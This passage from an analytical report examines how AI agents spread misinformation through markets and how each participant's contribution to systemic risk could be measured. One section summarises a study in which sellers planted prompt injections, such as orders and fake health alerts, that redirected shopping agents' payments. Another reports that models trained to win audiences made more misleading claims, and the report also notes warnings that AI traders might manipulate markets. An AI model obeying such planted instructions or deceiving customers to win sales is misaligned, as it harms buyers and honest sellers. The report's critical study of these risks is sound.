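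The fall in the share of correct orders is consistent with agents that traded competently on a false estimate. Suppose the true value is $100 and an agent firmly believes it is $80. The agent sells at $90, which counts as a wrong order, and buys at $70, which counts as a right one. Once the price hovers around $80, the agent buys about as often as it sells, so about 50% of its orders are correct, the same as if it traded at random.

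The size of the price error is harder to explain. If the price had followed the commentary's estimate, the average error would have been about $20 to $30. If the price had started at $100 and stayed there, as it roughly would under random trading, the error would have been $10. Following the estimate would therefore make the error two to three times as large, not five to seven times. Either the price fell well below the estimate, or the five-to-seven multiple compares the result with AI agents that read ordinary commentary, whose errors were much smaller. Each condition was also run only three times.

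A more serious problem is that the commentary included instructions to trade on the claim. An agent may have sold because it believed the claim or because it followed the instructions, and the experiment cannot show which. Sonnet, the most capable model, had the lowest share of correct orders. That fits the claim that better models can be riskier, but Sonnet may also have been better at following instructions. Testing the agents with the same claim but no instructions would help to distinguish these explanations.

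The simulated market also lacked anyone who knew the truth and did not read the commentary. In the price rule, random orders slow the price's movement towards a false value but do not change where it ends up. Well-informed traders would change this. Suppose a share a of the traders believes the false value V, a share b knows the true value F, and both groups trade equally strongly. The price then settles where their orders balance:

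price = (aV + bF)/(a + b)

With V at $80 and F at $100, the price settles at $90 if the groups are the same size and at $85 if three times as many traders read the commentary. This calculation is not in the paper and assumes that nobody runs out of money. The experiment therefore probably overstates how far a false report would move a liquid market full of specialists, though it may be more accurate for a small market where nearly everyone relies on the same feed.

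One participant could cause this kind of damage if it controlled the feed, as a data vendor or the provider of a news summary might. So could a participant that ran eight accounts posing as independent analysts. The experiment did not test whether a participant that supplied only one false comment, alongside seven honest ones, would have any effect. Ross and colleagues argue that mixing models would not remove errors caused by a shared feed, but each of their markets used only one model. They also acknowledge that real markets contain many related assets and traders who adapt, either of which could strengthen or weaken the effects.

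### One seller's false claims in a consumer market

Shopping agents face false information from sellers with an obvious interest in misleading them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included everything they had asked for, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating.

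The researchers then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The types tested included invented awards, certificates and reviews, warnings that nearby competitors might cause food poisoning, and prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the model. The basic prompt injection was an order to the customer's agent to choose the business. A stronger version was a fake emergency alert saying that health inspectors had closed a competitor.

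| Customer's model | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except for some response to the stronger injection |
| GPT-4o | Vulnerable to several tactics, including injection |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Vulnerable to injection, and also paid more to sellers with invented awards and reviews |

Prompt injection often redirected all of the vulnerable models' payments to the manipulative business. The stronger injection mixes false claims with a command, so, as with the commentary in the trading experiment, it is unclear which of the two caused the effect. The invented awards and reviews are a cleaner test of misinformation because they contained no instructions, and they still worked on the two small open-weight models.

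A seller's lie becomes a risk to the whole market when many customers use the same vulnerable model, because one product description may mislead them all. Honest suppliers also lose orders, even though they had no contact with the false claim.

Shopping agents may also stop looking before they find a correction. In separate tests, every model chose the first offer it received in 60% to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later offers, although the smallest, from GPT-4.1 with contractors, was 4.5-fold. A dishonest seller that answers first could therefore make the sale before a competitor's reply exposes the lie. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

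These markets did not change over time. Customers could not leave bad reviews or stop using a dishonest business, and the platform did not remove sellers. In a real shop, such responses would limit many lies, unless a seller could return under a new name or also fake the reviews. In 2025, Allouah and colleagues tested shopping agents in a mock online store and found that endorsements attracted agents and that small changes to a product's description could win a seller substantial market share. An accurate description can do this too, so some sellers will gain by learning which wording makes a popular model more likely to choose their product.

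### What financial authorities expect

Financial authorities treat AI mainly as something that could worsen known weaknesses. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) connect AI's features with established sources of systemic risk in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Ross and colleagues summarise the report as arguing that institutions that adopt similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) says the report calls for a "thoughtful and measured" response, which could include changes to the rules that keep banks and other financial firms sound.

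The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading models might learn to manipulate markets for profit, possibly even by deliberately causing a crisis, as TechYes' *Autonomous ai could crash trading markets* reported. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes one way this could happen, based on research by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein. Well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices are rising. The speculators' own purchases would create the misleading price, so they would not need to publish a false statement.

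All of these assessments concern potential harm. Single false messages moved market prices in 2025 and 2026, and AI agents have acted together on false information in simulations, but no authority appears to have documented both happening at once in a real market.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because supervisors may be unable to recognise one. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, listed reliance on a few AI suppliers and more correlated trading among its main concerns. In October 2025, it reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. To find out whether agents had amplified the tariff rumour, a supervisor would need to know which orders came from AI agents, which models those agents ran on and what the agents had read before 10:09.

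## How one participant's contribution is measured

Since the 2008 financial crisis, economists have tried to measure how much a single bank contributes to risk in the whole financial system. Their methods are a natural starting point for measuring the contribution of an AI provider or agent. But the difference between banks and providers affects what the measures show, because a bank in trouble loses its own money, while a provider whose model misinforms hospital buyers may lose nothing.

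### Measures developed for banks

A bank's value at risk (VaR) is the loss it stays below in a given share of periods. If its weekly VaR at the 99% level is $50 million, it loses more than that in about one week out of a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, extended the idea to the whole system. CoVaR is the system's VaR when one institution is in a certain state, and ΔCoVaR compares two states:

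ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when the institution is in distress − CoVaR when it is in its normal state

An institution is in distress when its loss equals its own VaR, and in its normal state when its loss equals its median loss. If the system's 99% loss is 10% when a bank is in distress and 4% when the bank is in its normal state, the bank's ΔCoVaR is six percentage points. Defining distress by each bank's own VaR makes it equally likely for every bank. If distress were instead a fixed loss, such as 20%, a cautious bank could look more dangerous than a reckless one, because that loss would be a more extreme event for the cautious bank. To compare large and small banks, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply ΔCoVaR by the bank's market value.

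The estimates of ΔCoVaR use the weekly share returns of listed banks, brokers, insurers and property companies from 1971 to 2013. Among leading American institutions, a firm's own VaR was only weakly related to its ΔCoVaR, so supervisors who assess each bank's risk in isolation can miss the banks that contribute most to systemic risk.

Marginal expected shortfall (MES), as Viral Acharya and colleagues use it, reverses the condition. It is an institution's average loss in the periods when the whole system does worst, so it measures exposure. Swapping the two sides makes it a measure of contribution. *On Joint Marginal Expected Shortfall and Associated Contribution Risk Measures* (2024) lists a version that subtracts Y's ordinary average loss from its average loss when X is under stress. If Y is the system and X is a bank, the result is the bank's contribution. Readers of an MES figure therefore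 need to know which side was under stress.

In 2012, Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced DebtRank, which measures the share of a financial system's total economic value that one bank's failure affects. It traces the failure along known loans. Suppose bank A fails owing bank B $30 million, and B has $60 million of capital. If B recovers nothing, it loses half its capital and passes on half as much distress as it would if it failed. A third bank that has lent B 20% of its own capital then loses 10% of that capital. Each bank passes on distress only once.

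The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, uses a simpler method to identify globally important ones. It scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, connections to other institutions, how hard its services are to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. A bank with 3% of the worldwide total on every indicator scores 300 points. This puts it in the second of five bands, where it must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The score reflects how much damage a bank's failure would do but leaves out how likely the failure is.

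| Measure | What it estimates | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | How much worse the system's bad case is when the institution is in distress | Contribution |
| Marginal expected shortfall | The institution's average loss when the system does worst | Exposure |
| DebtRank | The share of the system's value that the institution's failure would affect | Contribution |
| Bank indicator score | Size, connections and other features that would make a failure costly | Potential contribution |

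### Why these measures do not prove causation

Adrian and Brunnermeier write that ΔCoVaR captures contribution "in a non-causal sense". It combines the effects banks have on each other with the effects of risks they share. If two banks hold similar property loans and property prices collapse, both will be in distress in the system's worst weeks, even if neither harmed the other.

In the pump example, ΔCoVaR would rank the contributions in the wrong order. The small clinic that orders by telephone has its worst weeks when the whole system does, so its ΔCoVaR is high. The provider's losses are unrelated to the shortage, so its ΔCoVaR is about zero.

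A version of ΔCoVaR for AI would have to define distress by a provider's errors instead of its losses. But a model with twelve users that relies on the same trade blog as the popular model would be wrong at the same times, and would get the same ΔCoVaR. Multiplying by the number of users would correct most of this error, but it would not show whether the model or the blog was the cause.

There is also too little data. Extreme events are rare by definition, so a risk estimate can look reassuring after some good years and then jump when the next one happens (Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the New York Fed's economists, 2011). The 42 years of share returns contain about 22 weeks so bad that they occur only once in a hundred weeks. ChatGPT has existed for about 200 weeks, which would contain about two such weeks, and providers have replaced their models many times in that period.

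DebtRank models how distress spreads between banks, but its result depends on the assumed rule for that spread. An equivalent for AI would replace loans with reliance, such as a hospital chain getting half its stock figures from one data service. Supervisors can require banks to report what they lend each other, but nobody keeps a register of which agents rely on which sources. The indicator scores don't model how distress spreads and rest instead on the reasonable assumption that a large, well-connected bank would do more damage if it failed.

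### Dividing responsibility among four providers

Attribution is difficult even when all the facts are known. Take again the four providers that hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users, and suppose harm occurs if more than half of users are misinformed. If all four make the same error, everyone is misinformed and the harm occurs.

One test is whether a provider's error would have been enough to cause the harm by itself. No provider has more than half of the users, so none passes. Another test is whether the harm would have disappeared without the provider's error. Without the largest provider's error, 60% of users would still be misinformed, so again none passes. Under either test, no provider is responsible for a harm that the four clearly caused together.

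In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the winnings of a game among its players that avoids this problem. To apply it here, suppose the providers make their errors one after another, and the provider whose error takes the misinformed share above half is held responsible. Four providers can come in 24 orders, and a provider's Shapley value is the fraction of these orders in which it is responsible. Each group in the second column of the table accounts for two of the 24 orders.

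| Provider | Groups that it takes above half by joining them | Orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30; 20; 30 and 20; 30 and 10; 20 and 10 | 10 | 5/12 |
| 30% | 40; 40 and 10; 20 and 10 | 6 | 3/12 |
| 20% | 40; 40 and 10; 30 and 10 | 6 | 3/12 |
| 10% | 30 and 20 | 2 | 1/12 |

For n participants, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over all groups without participant i, |S| is the number of participants in the group, and v is the harm a group causes. The values add up to the total harm, participants with identical effects get equal values, and a participant that never changes the outcome gets zero.

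The provider with 30% of users gets the same value as the one with 20%. Harm occurs only if the largest provider and at least one of these two err, or if all three smaller providers err. The 30% and 20% providers are interchangeable in both cases, so the extra ten percentage points never change the outcome.

The result also depends on the threshold. If harm occurred only when more than 60% of users were misinformed, the values would be 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. The 20% provider's responsibility would fall by two thirds, although its behaviour and number of users would be the same.

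With no threshold, the division changes again. The earlier calculation of each provider's part of the variance, which split joint terms equally between two providers, also gives Shapley values, for a harm that grows with the square of the average error. Another variant, named after Robert Aumann and Shapley, lets every participant's involvement rise gradually and together from zero to its full level, and adds up each one's effect along the way. If harm depends smoothly on the share of users misinformed, this gives each provider exactly its share of users. (The comparison below does not come from a published study.)

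| Provider | Harm above 50% | Harm above 60% | Variance, independent errors | Gradual involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 58% | 53% | 40% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| 10% | 8% | 8% | 3% | 10% |

The gradual version suits an error that reaches only some of a provider's users, and the threshold versions suit one that reaches all of them at once. The gradual version is also much easier to compute. Calculating the exact Shapley value requires knowing the harm from every possible group of participants, and there are 16 groups for four participants and about a million for twenty. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann–Shapley method to divide an outcome among a million simulated agents in milliseconds. Its results agree with estimated Shapley values in cases small enough to compute both.

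### The expected harm of one agent

Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use for expected credit losses, which multiplies the probability of default by the share lost and the amount at stake. For an agent, they propose

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability that an agent takes at least one harmful action before someone reviews its work is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps before the review. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the fraction of it that nobody reverses. That fraction is 1 − dr, where d is the chance of detecting the harm in time and r is the chance of repairing it once detected. Reach is the number of accounts, records or customers an action can affect, including through permissions the agent doesn't normally use.

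Suppose the data service that supplies forty hospital chains has a 0.1% chance of a harmful misreading at each step and works for 100 steps between reviews. The probability of at least one misreading between reviews is then 9.5%. An unrepaired misreading costs each chain $10,000. Staff detect 60% of misreadings in time and repair half of those, so the average loss per chain is $7,000. The expected harm is 0.095 × $7,000 × 40, or about $27,000. Doubling the steps raises the probability to 18.1%, slightly less than double. Nagaraj and Lee write that it rises more than proportionally, but this contradicts their formula.

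More seriously, the three factors tend to rise together. A single attack can make harmful actions more likely, suppress the records that would reveal them and give the agent wider access. In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the three averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but caused 98% of the worst 1%.

These figures are again illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is estimating the real ones. Harmful actions are rare and attackers change their methods, so past frequencies don't predict future ones well. The formula also covers only one agent at a time, so it would give the data service the same expected harm whether or not the forty chains had a second source, unless someone adjusted the severity by hand.

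### Measures of networks and information systems

Influence weight is the share of a group's final belief that comes from one participant, which fits the idea of contribution more closely. Calculating it requires a table of how much weight each agent gives every other agent. Researchers have ranked banks in a similar way, counting links to important banks more heavily than links to unimportant ones. The evidence for AI agents is indirect. Abedini and colleagues showed that a related equation describes groups of four to eight agents well, but nobody appears to have calculated influence weights for a large network of deployed agents. A participant with a high weight does no harm if it is right, so the measure has to be combined with an error rate.

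Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, propose an Information Pollution Index for a whole information market. It is a weighted average of four parts, and the weights reflect how strongly each part affects social welfare. Since outsiders cannot observe the parts directly, each has a stand-in:

- For the share of attention that goes to low-quality content, the index uses that content's share of all impressions, meaning how often people see it.
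- For lost welfare, it uses complaints, weighted by how serious the reported harm is.
- For declining trust, it uses how many more users leave a platform after seeing a lot of low-quality content.
- For the technological risk, it uses how much less accurately detectors recognise the output of new models.

Zhang and Zhang tested the index in a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers. It correlated with welfare at −0.84 and rose by 22% during a simulated fake-news event. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because lost welfare is one of the index's four parts, so the index would fall as welfare rose even if the other three parts were useless. The simulation also casts doubt on the claim that a lower index always means higher welfare. A combination of policies produced the highest welfare (79.8) with an index of 0.636, while a technology intervention produced a lower index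 (0.622) but also lower welfare (79.3).

The index describes the health of the whole system, so regulators cannot use it to identify who is responsible for a change. They could break down its first part by source, because the impressions from each source add up to the total. A regulator with a platform's data could calculate what percentage of all impressions came from one source's false content.

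### What the Contagion Tensor measures

Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, tries to measure how far AI agents influence one another's answers. The method sorts answers into categories and calculates, for each type of input, agent and time step, how far the distribution of answers is from an even spread over all categories. The tensor is the three-dimensional table of these distances. The coupling amplification factor is the average distance in one experimental condition divided by the average in a baseline condition. Liu interprets a factor above one as amplified coupling and a factor below one as agents becoming more alike.

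The most useful part of the paper is its audit of its own claims. In a simulation, the factor averaged 1.40 for agents that worked with images and 0.84 for those that worked with text. The difference came from one piece of code that treated images differently, rather than from an effect of images on groups. When Liu disabled that code and kept the random numbers and all other settings the same, the factor for images fell to 0.87. An earlier result of 3.3 for text, based on five repetitions, turned out to be noise. For any claim that a behaviour emerged from a group of simulated agents, Liu recommends finding the code that could have produced it by design, disabling that code and measuring again.

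The audit covers 11 conditions, five of which Liu tested on real models. It lists three of the four main versions of the factor as unverified. For text, the factor was close to one with both DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, so the tests detected no coupling. The factor fell to 0.88 when the agents had different personas and rose to 1.72 when GPT-4o-mini received real images.

The test lacked a comparison needed to support Liu's reading of the 1.72 as a real effect of images on coupling. Its baseline was isolated agents working with text, with no isolated agents that also received images, so the result could simply mean that GPT-4o-mini's answers to images are more lopsided. In the simulation, even isolated agents with images had a factor of about 1.5. The result for personas is also less informative than it seems. Instead of the agents exchanging arguments, a formula mixed 30% of the group's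 average into each agent's distribution at regular intervals, which automatically pulls different agents together.

The factor has another drawback when applied to misinformation. If every agent in a network adopted the false report of a pump shortage, their answers would move away from an even spread and the factor would rise, even though the agents had become more alike. Liu also defines a version that compares agents directly with each other, but the paper reports it as both 1.53 and 1.15 for the same simulated condition. Liu acknowledges that the factor does not measure content and that there is no independent standard to check it against.

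### Replaying a failure

A more direct way to find out who caused a failure is to rerun the events without one participant's action. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated economies, financial markets and social networks. It treats every action by every agent as a separate player in Shapley's game. To remove an action, it replaces it with one that experts have marked as safe and continues the simulation from there. The Shapley values of an agent's actions add up to its contribution to, for instance, a market crash.

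The researchers checked their estimates against exact Shapley values in small cases with four agents and five time steps. With 1,000 random samples, the similarity between the two was usually above 0.99, where 1 means the two sets are in the same proportions. This confirms the arithmetic, but not that the simulated causes resemble real ones or that the experts chose the right substitute actions. For example, replacing a false shortage report with silence gives a different contribution from replacing it with a correction.

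Tang and colleagues found that a small number of agents usually drove the extreme events. In the simulated economy, most of the risk had built up between a fifth and just over half of the way to the event, while in the market and the social network it usually built up just before. An investigator who looked only at the last few actions would therefore miss the agents responsible in some systems.

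Engineers who repair teams of agents often cannot rerun events and have to work from a log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models could find the cause of a failure from such logs. The best method named the responsible agent in about 54% of cases and the decisive step in 14%. Newer models may do better, but these failures were comparatively easy to investigate because the log was complete and the task had a known right answer. In a market, no single log contains the blog post, the model's answer and the orders of forty hospital chains.

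| Method | What an outsider can obtain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR, based on errors | Errors on questions that the outsider asks | A regular record of the system's losses |
| Influence weight | The sources that chatbots link to | Private messages between agents, and the weight each one carries |
| Nagaraj and Lee's expected harm | Error rates of public models in tests | Real error rates, repair records and the agent's permissions |
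| Information Pollution Index | Accuracy of public detectors | Impressions, complaints and departures, which platforms hold |
| Contagion Tensor | All inputs, for an experiment on public models | Answers of agents already in use |
| Replay with Shapley values | All inputs, for the outsider's own simulation | A way to rerun real events |
| Failure attribution from logs | Logs that researchers have released | Logs that cover more than one company |

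### A minimum set of measurements

Nobody can yet calculate a provider's contribution directly, so it makes sense to start with the quantities that most methods need. Five would supply much of the necessary information: share of use, error rate by topic, correlation of errors with those of rivals, speed of correction and ease of replacement.

A hypothetical example combines them. Suppose 1,000 buyers a day ask a model about infusion pumps, and one provider serves 40% of them. If its model gives a false answer for five days, it misinforms 2,000 buyers. Without this provider, those buyers would have asked rival models, and 60% would have received the same false answer, so the provider's contribution is the other 800. If the provider had corrected the answer after 16 hours, its contribution would have been about 107. If the buyers could not have switched to another model, all 2,000 would count.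 If the model is wrong in this way about one product in 50, the expected contribution is 16 misinformed buyers per product.

The calculation gives the number of misinformed buyers, but not whether enough of them order early to empty the warehouse. Determining that also requires knowing how often several providers fail on the same question, and the average correlation is a poor predictor of this.

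| Measurement | What is public today |
|---|---|
| Share of use | Providers announce user totals when they choose to, and surveys cover the use of chatbots for news. There are no regular figures by topic, and user totals leave out people who reach a model through another company's product. |
| Error rate by topic | The EBU and BBC have tested news, and several groups have tested Russian disinformation. Providers publish some accuracy tests with new models. Niche subjects such as medical supplies have little coverage. |
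| Correlation with rivals | Researchers have published results for many models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Providers do not appear to report it. |
| Speed of correction | Only individual cases are known, such as xAI's corrections to Grok. |
| Ease of replacement | Hardly anything is public. Outsiders can compare the answers of rival models, but they do not know how long a hospital chain would need to move its agents to another one. |

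Outsiders can collect much of the evidence on errors and correlation by asking public models the same questions every week, which would also show how long a known error persists. Measuring share of use and ease of replacement requires information from providers and their business customers. Some laws already use the number of users or the computing power behind a model as a sign of its importance, and the next section discusses these thresholds.

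### Whether to combine them in one score

A single score can suggest more precision than the data allow, though it appeals to supervisors who have to decide which provider to examine first. Nagaraj and Lee object to such scores on principle. One failure may leak customer records, misdirect money and break a rule, and they see no defensible rate for converting one of these harms into another. The weights in a combined score therefore depend on a value judgement that the final number doesn't show. The Basel Committee's equal weights are also a convention, since nobody has shown that size matters exactly as much as complexity.

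Publishing the five measurements separately avoids hidden weights, but a supervisor who has to choose between two providers will still weigh them, perhaps less openly. A better safeguard is to calculate the score in several reasonable ways and rely only on the results on which they agree. In the four-provider example, all four methods rank the 40% provider first, and none ranks a smaller provider above a larger one. However, the 20% provider's calculated contribution ranges from 8% to 25%, depending on the method.

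Scores of this quality can support broad bands like those for banks, but they are a weak basis for a charge that rises with every point. *Taking the risk out of systemic risk measurement*, by Guntay and Kupiec, describes economists' proposals for such charges on banks, some of which would tax large institutions or set their capital requirements according to their CoVaR or marginal expected shortfall. Under such a charge, a provider like the 20% one could see its bill triple because an analyst lowered the threshold for harm from 60% to 50%.

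Even broad bands give participants a reason to manage their scores. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank reported in 2019 that systemically important banks lowered their capital requirements by reducing some activities at the end of the year, when the indicators are measured. An AI provider could likewise correct only its answers to the questions a supervisor always asks. The supervisor would then have to keep changing the questions while retaining enough old ones to compare one year with the next.

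## Why the participant does not bear the cost, and what rules and safeguards can change

When a provider's model falsely reports a pump shortage, the hospitals pay for the early orders and the provider keeps its subscribers' fees. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on others instead of the actor who causes it. Externalities lead to too little care even when everyone means well.

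Suppose a provider could prevent false shortage reports by checking its answers against the makers' own figures, at a cost of $20,000 a year. Without the checks, there is a 10% chance each year of a false report that costs hospitals $500,000, so their expected loss is $50,000. The provider expects to lose only $5,000 from customers who leave after the error. The checks are clearly worth their price, but the provider loses $15,000 by making them. It would start checking only if it had to pay at least 30% of the hospitals' expected loss. (The figures are invented.)

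Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar gap for agents that can pass problems to one another. Each agent's owner invests too little in prevention, and the shortfall grows the further that agent's failures spread. The incentive to prevent failures is therefore weakest for the participants that contribute most to systemic risk.

Damage to its reputation makes a participant bear more of the harm it causes when users notice an error and know whose it was. Users could see that Grok was inserting remarks about South Africa into conversations about baseball, and xAI reacted quickly. But the hospitals in the pump example may never blame the model, because their own orders make its forecast come true.

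### How AI can reduce the supply of true reports

If buyers get the news from the example's trade blog through a chatbot, they stop visiting the blog, and it loses advertising income that could have paid someone to phone the pump maker. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models this problem mathematically. In the model, newspapers, journals and websites produce both true and false content and earn money when people visit them. False content is cheaper to produce because it requires no investigation. Only some readers can recognise false content, and they ignore it. Information also goes out of date, so the stock shrinks unless producers keep adding to it.

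Even if nobody publishes falsehoods, AI can reduce this stock of information by diverting visits. The effect gets much worse beyond a certain point because producers need existing information to discover anything new. With the values Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose for their charts, raising the share of time readers spend with AI or other intermediaries from 20% to 40% shrinks the long-run stock by about 19%, and raising it from 20% to 50% shrinks the stock by about 43%. Just above 50%, production can no longer keep up and the stock falls to zero. These percentages are calculated from the paper's equations, but the values are illustrative, so the 50% mark is not a forecast. A temporary drop can also become permanent if it leaves producers with too little to build on.

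AI also makes existing information easier to find and use, which can hide a decline in the production of new information. Readers are better off at first because they get a larger share of what is known, even if producers are already adding less. Eventually they may know less than they did before AI, or more if AI lowers the cost of reporting enough to raise production.

More accurate chatbots can further reduce visits to sources. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that errors currently limit this loss, since people who cannot fully trust an answer still check the original source. If chatbots become reliable enough that hardly anyone checks, the sources lose the income they depend on. For news, this limit already looks weak, since few people in the Reuters Institute survey regularly clicked through from a chatbot.

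Falsehoods enter the model through two quantities. Call the share of readers who recognise them ω, and the cost of false content as a fraction of the cost of true content θ. If both groups of readers value information equally, the share of new content that is false is

1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]ᵏ

or zero if this is negative. The exponent k depends on how quickly readers' attention levels off as producers publish more, and it is 2 with the values used for the charts. The formula implies a simple rule, which the paper does not spell out: producers publish only true content as long as ω + θ is at least 1.

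| Readers who recognise falsehoods | False content costs 50% as much as true content | 30% as much | 10% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% false | 0% | 80% |
| 60% | 0% | 59% | 97% |
| 40% | 56% | 92% | 99% |

False content takes over so quickly because producers keep switching to it as long as it attracts more attention than true content. They stop only when true content is so scarce that discerning readers give it more attention. The percentages are shares of what producers publish, and a discerning reader would still read only the true part.

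Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are confident that AI makes falsehoods relatively cheaper. They are less sure how AI affects readers' ability to recognise falsehoods, since it can help both to disguise and to detect them, but they presume that it helps more with disguise.

The model leaves out several things that protect real news. It has no subscriptions, and its producers do not lose future readers when they publish a falsehood. The paper cites a 2025 field experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues in which concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news generally but raised demand for the most trusted outlets. It also cites studies in which news aggregators sent additional readers to publishers. These effects could offset part of the decline, but the model does not show how much.

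Competition between providers may make the problem worse. A monopoly provider would have a reason to preserve its sources because its product depends on them, but a provider with many rivals gains little from restraint, since the others would keep taking visits from those sources. This is an argument against breaking up a dominant provider, although Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet only suggest it and leave the analysis to later research.

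### Three places where incentives fail

Zhang and Zhang also start from the cost of falsehood, but they look more closely at the platform between producers and readers. They assume that AI replaces people in making low-quality content and only assists them in making good content. Cheaper AI therefore lowers the cost of low-quality content more. They identify three failures that follow:

- Producers of low-quality content do not pay for the harm to readers or for the loss of trust in other content.
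- The platform earns money from attention, so it may moderate less and promote low-quality content more than would be best for society.
- Readers who check a claim help everyone else, because checking makes quality easier to recognise, but nobody pays them for it. They therefore check too little.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's equations leave out the second failure because they include no platform that decides what people see. Zhang and Zhang don't list Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's main concern, that good producers lose visits to the intermediary that uses their work. A policy based on only one of the papers would overlook one of these problems. For example, a tax on low-quality content would not bring back the trade blog's readers.

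Zhang and Zhang conclude that each failure needs its own policy instrument. They propose taxes on low-quality content, standards for recording where content comes from, and a legal duty for platforms to act in their users' interest. They also acknowledge that such measures can lead to censorship or discriminatory enforcement, and that regulators issuing tradable pollution permits would struggle to define an upper limit on pollution. Their model classifies content as high or low quality by its objective effect on people's decisions, which avoids this difficulty. A regulator would have to classify content itself, often before the effect was known.

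### Training models to win customers

A participant can also benefit from falsehoods without anyone choosing to lie. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on pairs of messages and picked a favourite from each. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

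The training worked to some extent. On social media, the simulated audience preferred the second version of Qwen to the original in 57.5% of comparisons. El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for false or misleading claims in messages about products, candidates and articles that the models had not seen in training.

| Task | Model | Misleading messages before training | After training on winning messages | After also training on comments |
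|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The rates rose in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, a post about a bombing changed the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

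The best-known result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. That is still lower than Llama's rate before any training, and Llama's rate fell. Some other headline figures combine results from different training methods or models. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from the other. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

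It is also unclear how much the selection of winning messages for training contributed to the false claims. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half after this training, yet the audience hardly preferred the new pitches to the old ones. Perhaps any further training on lively marketing text makes a small model more likely to make false claims. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help settle this.

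El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more attractive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason. Neither the people nor the simulated audience could buy the product, find out that a claim was false and stop trusting the seller. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's terms, hardly anyone in this audience could recognise a falsehood. The experiment therefore applies best to one-off sales and unfamiliar subjects. Small increases can still matter when one model has many users. An increase of three percentage points means about 30,000 more misleading posts per million.

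### What European law counts

The EU regulates these risks mainly through two laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The AI Act covers AI models.

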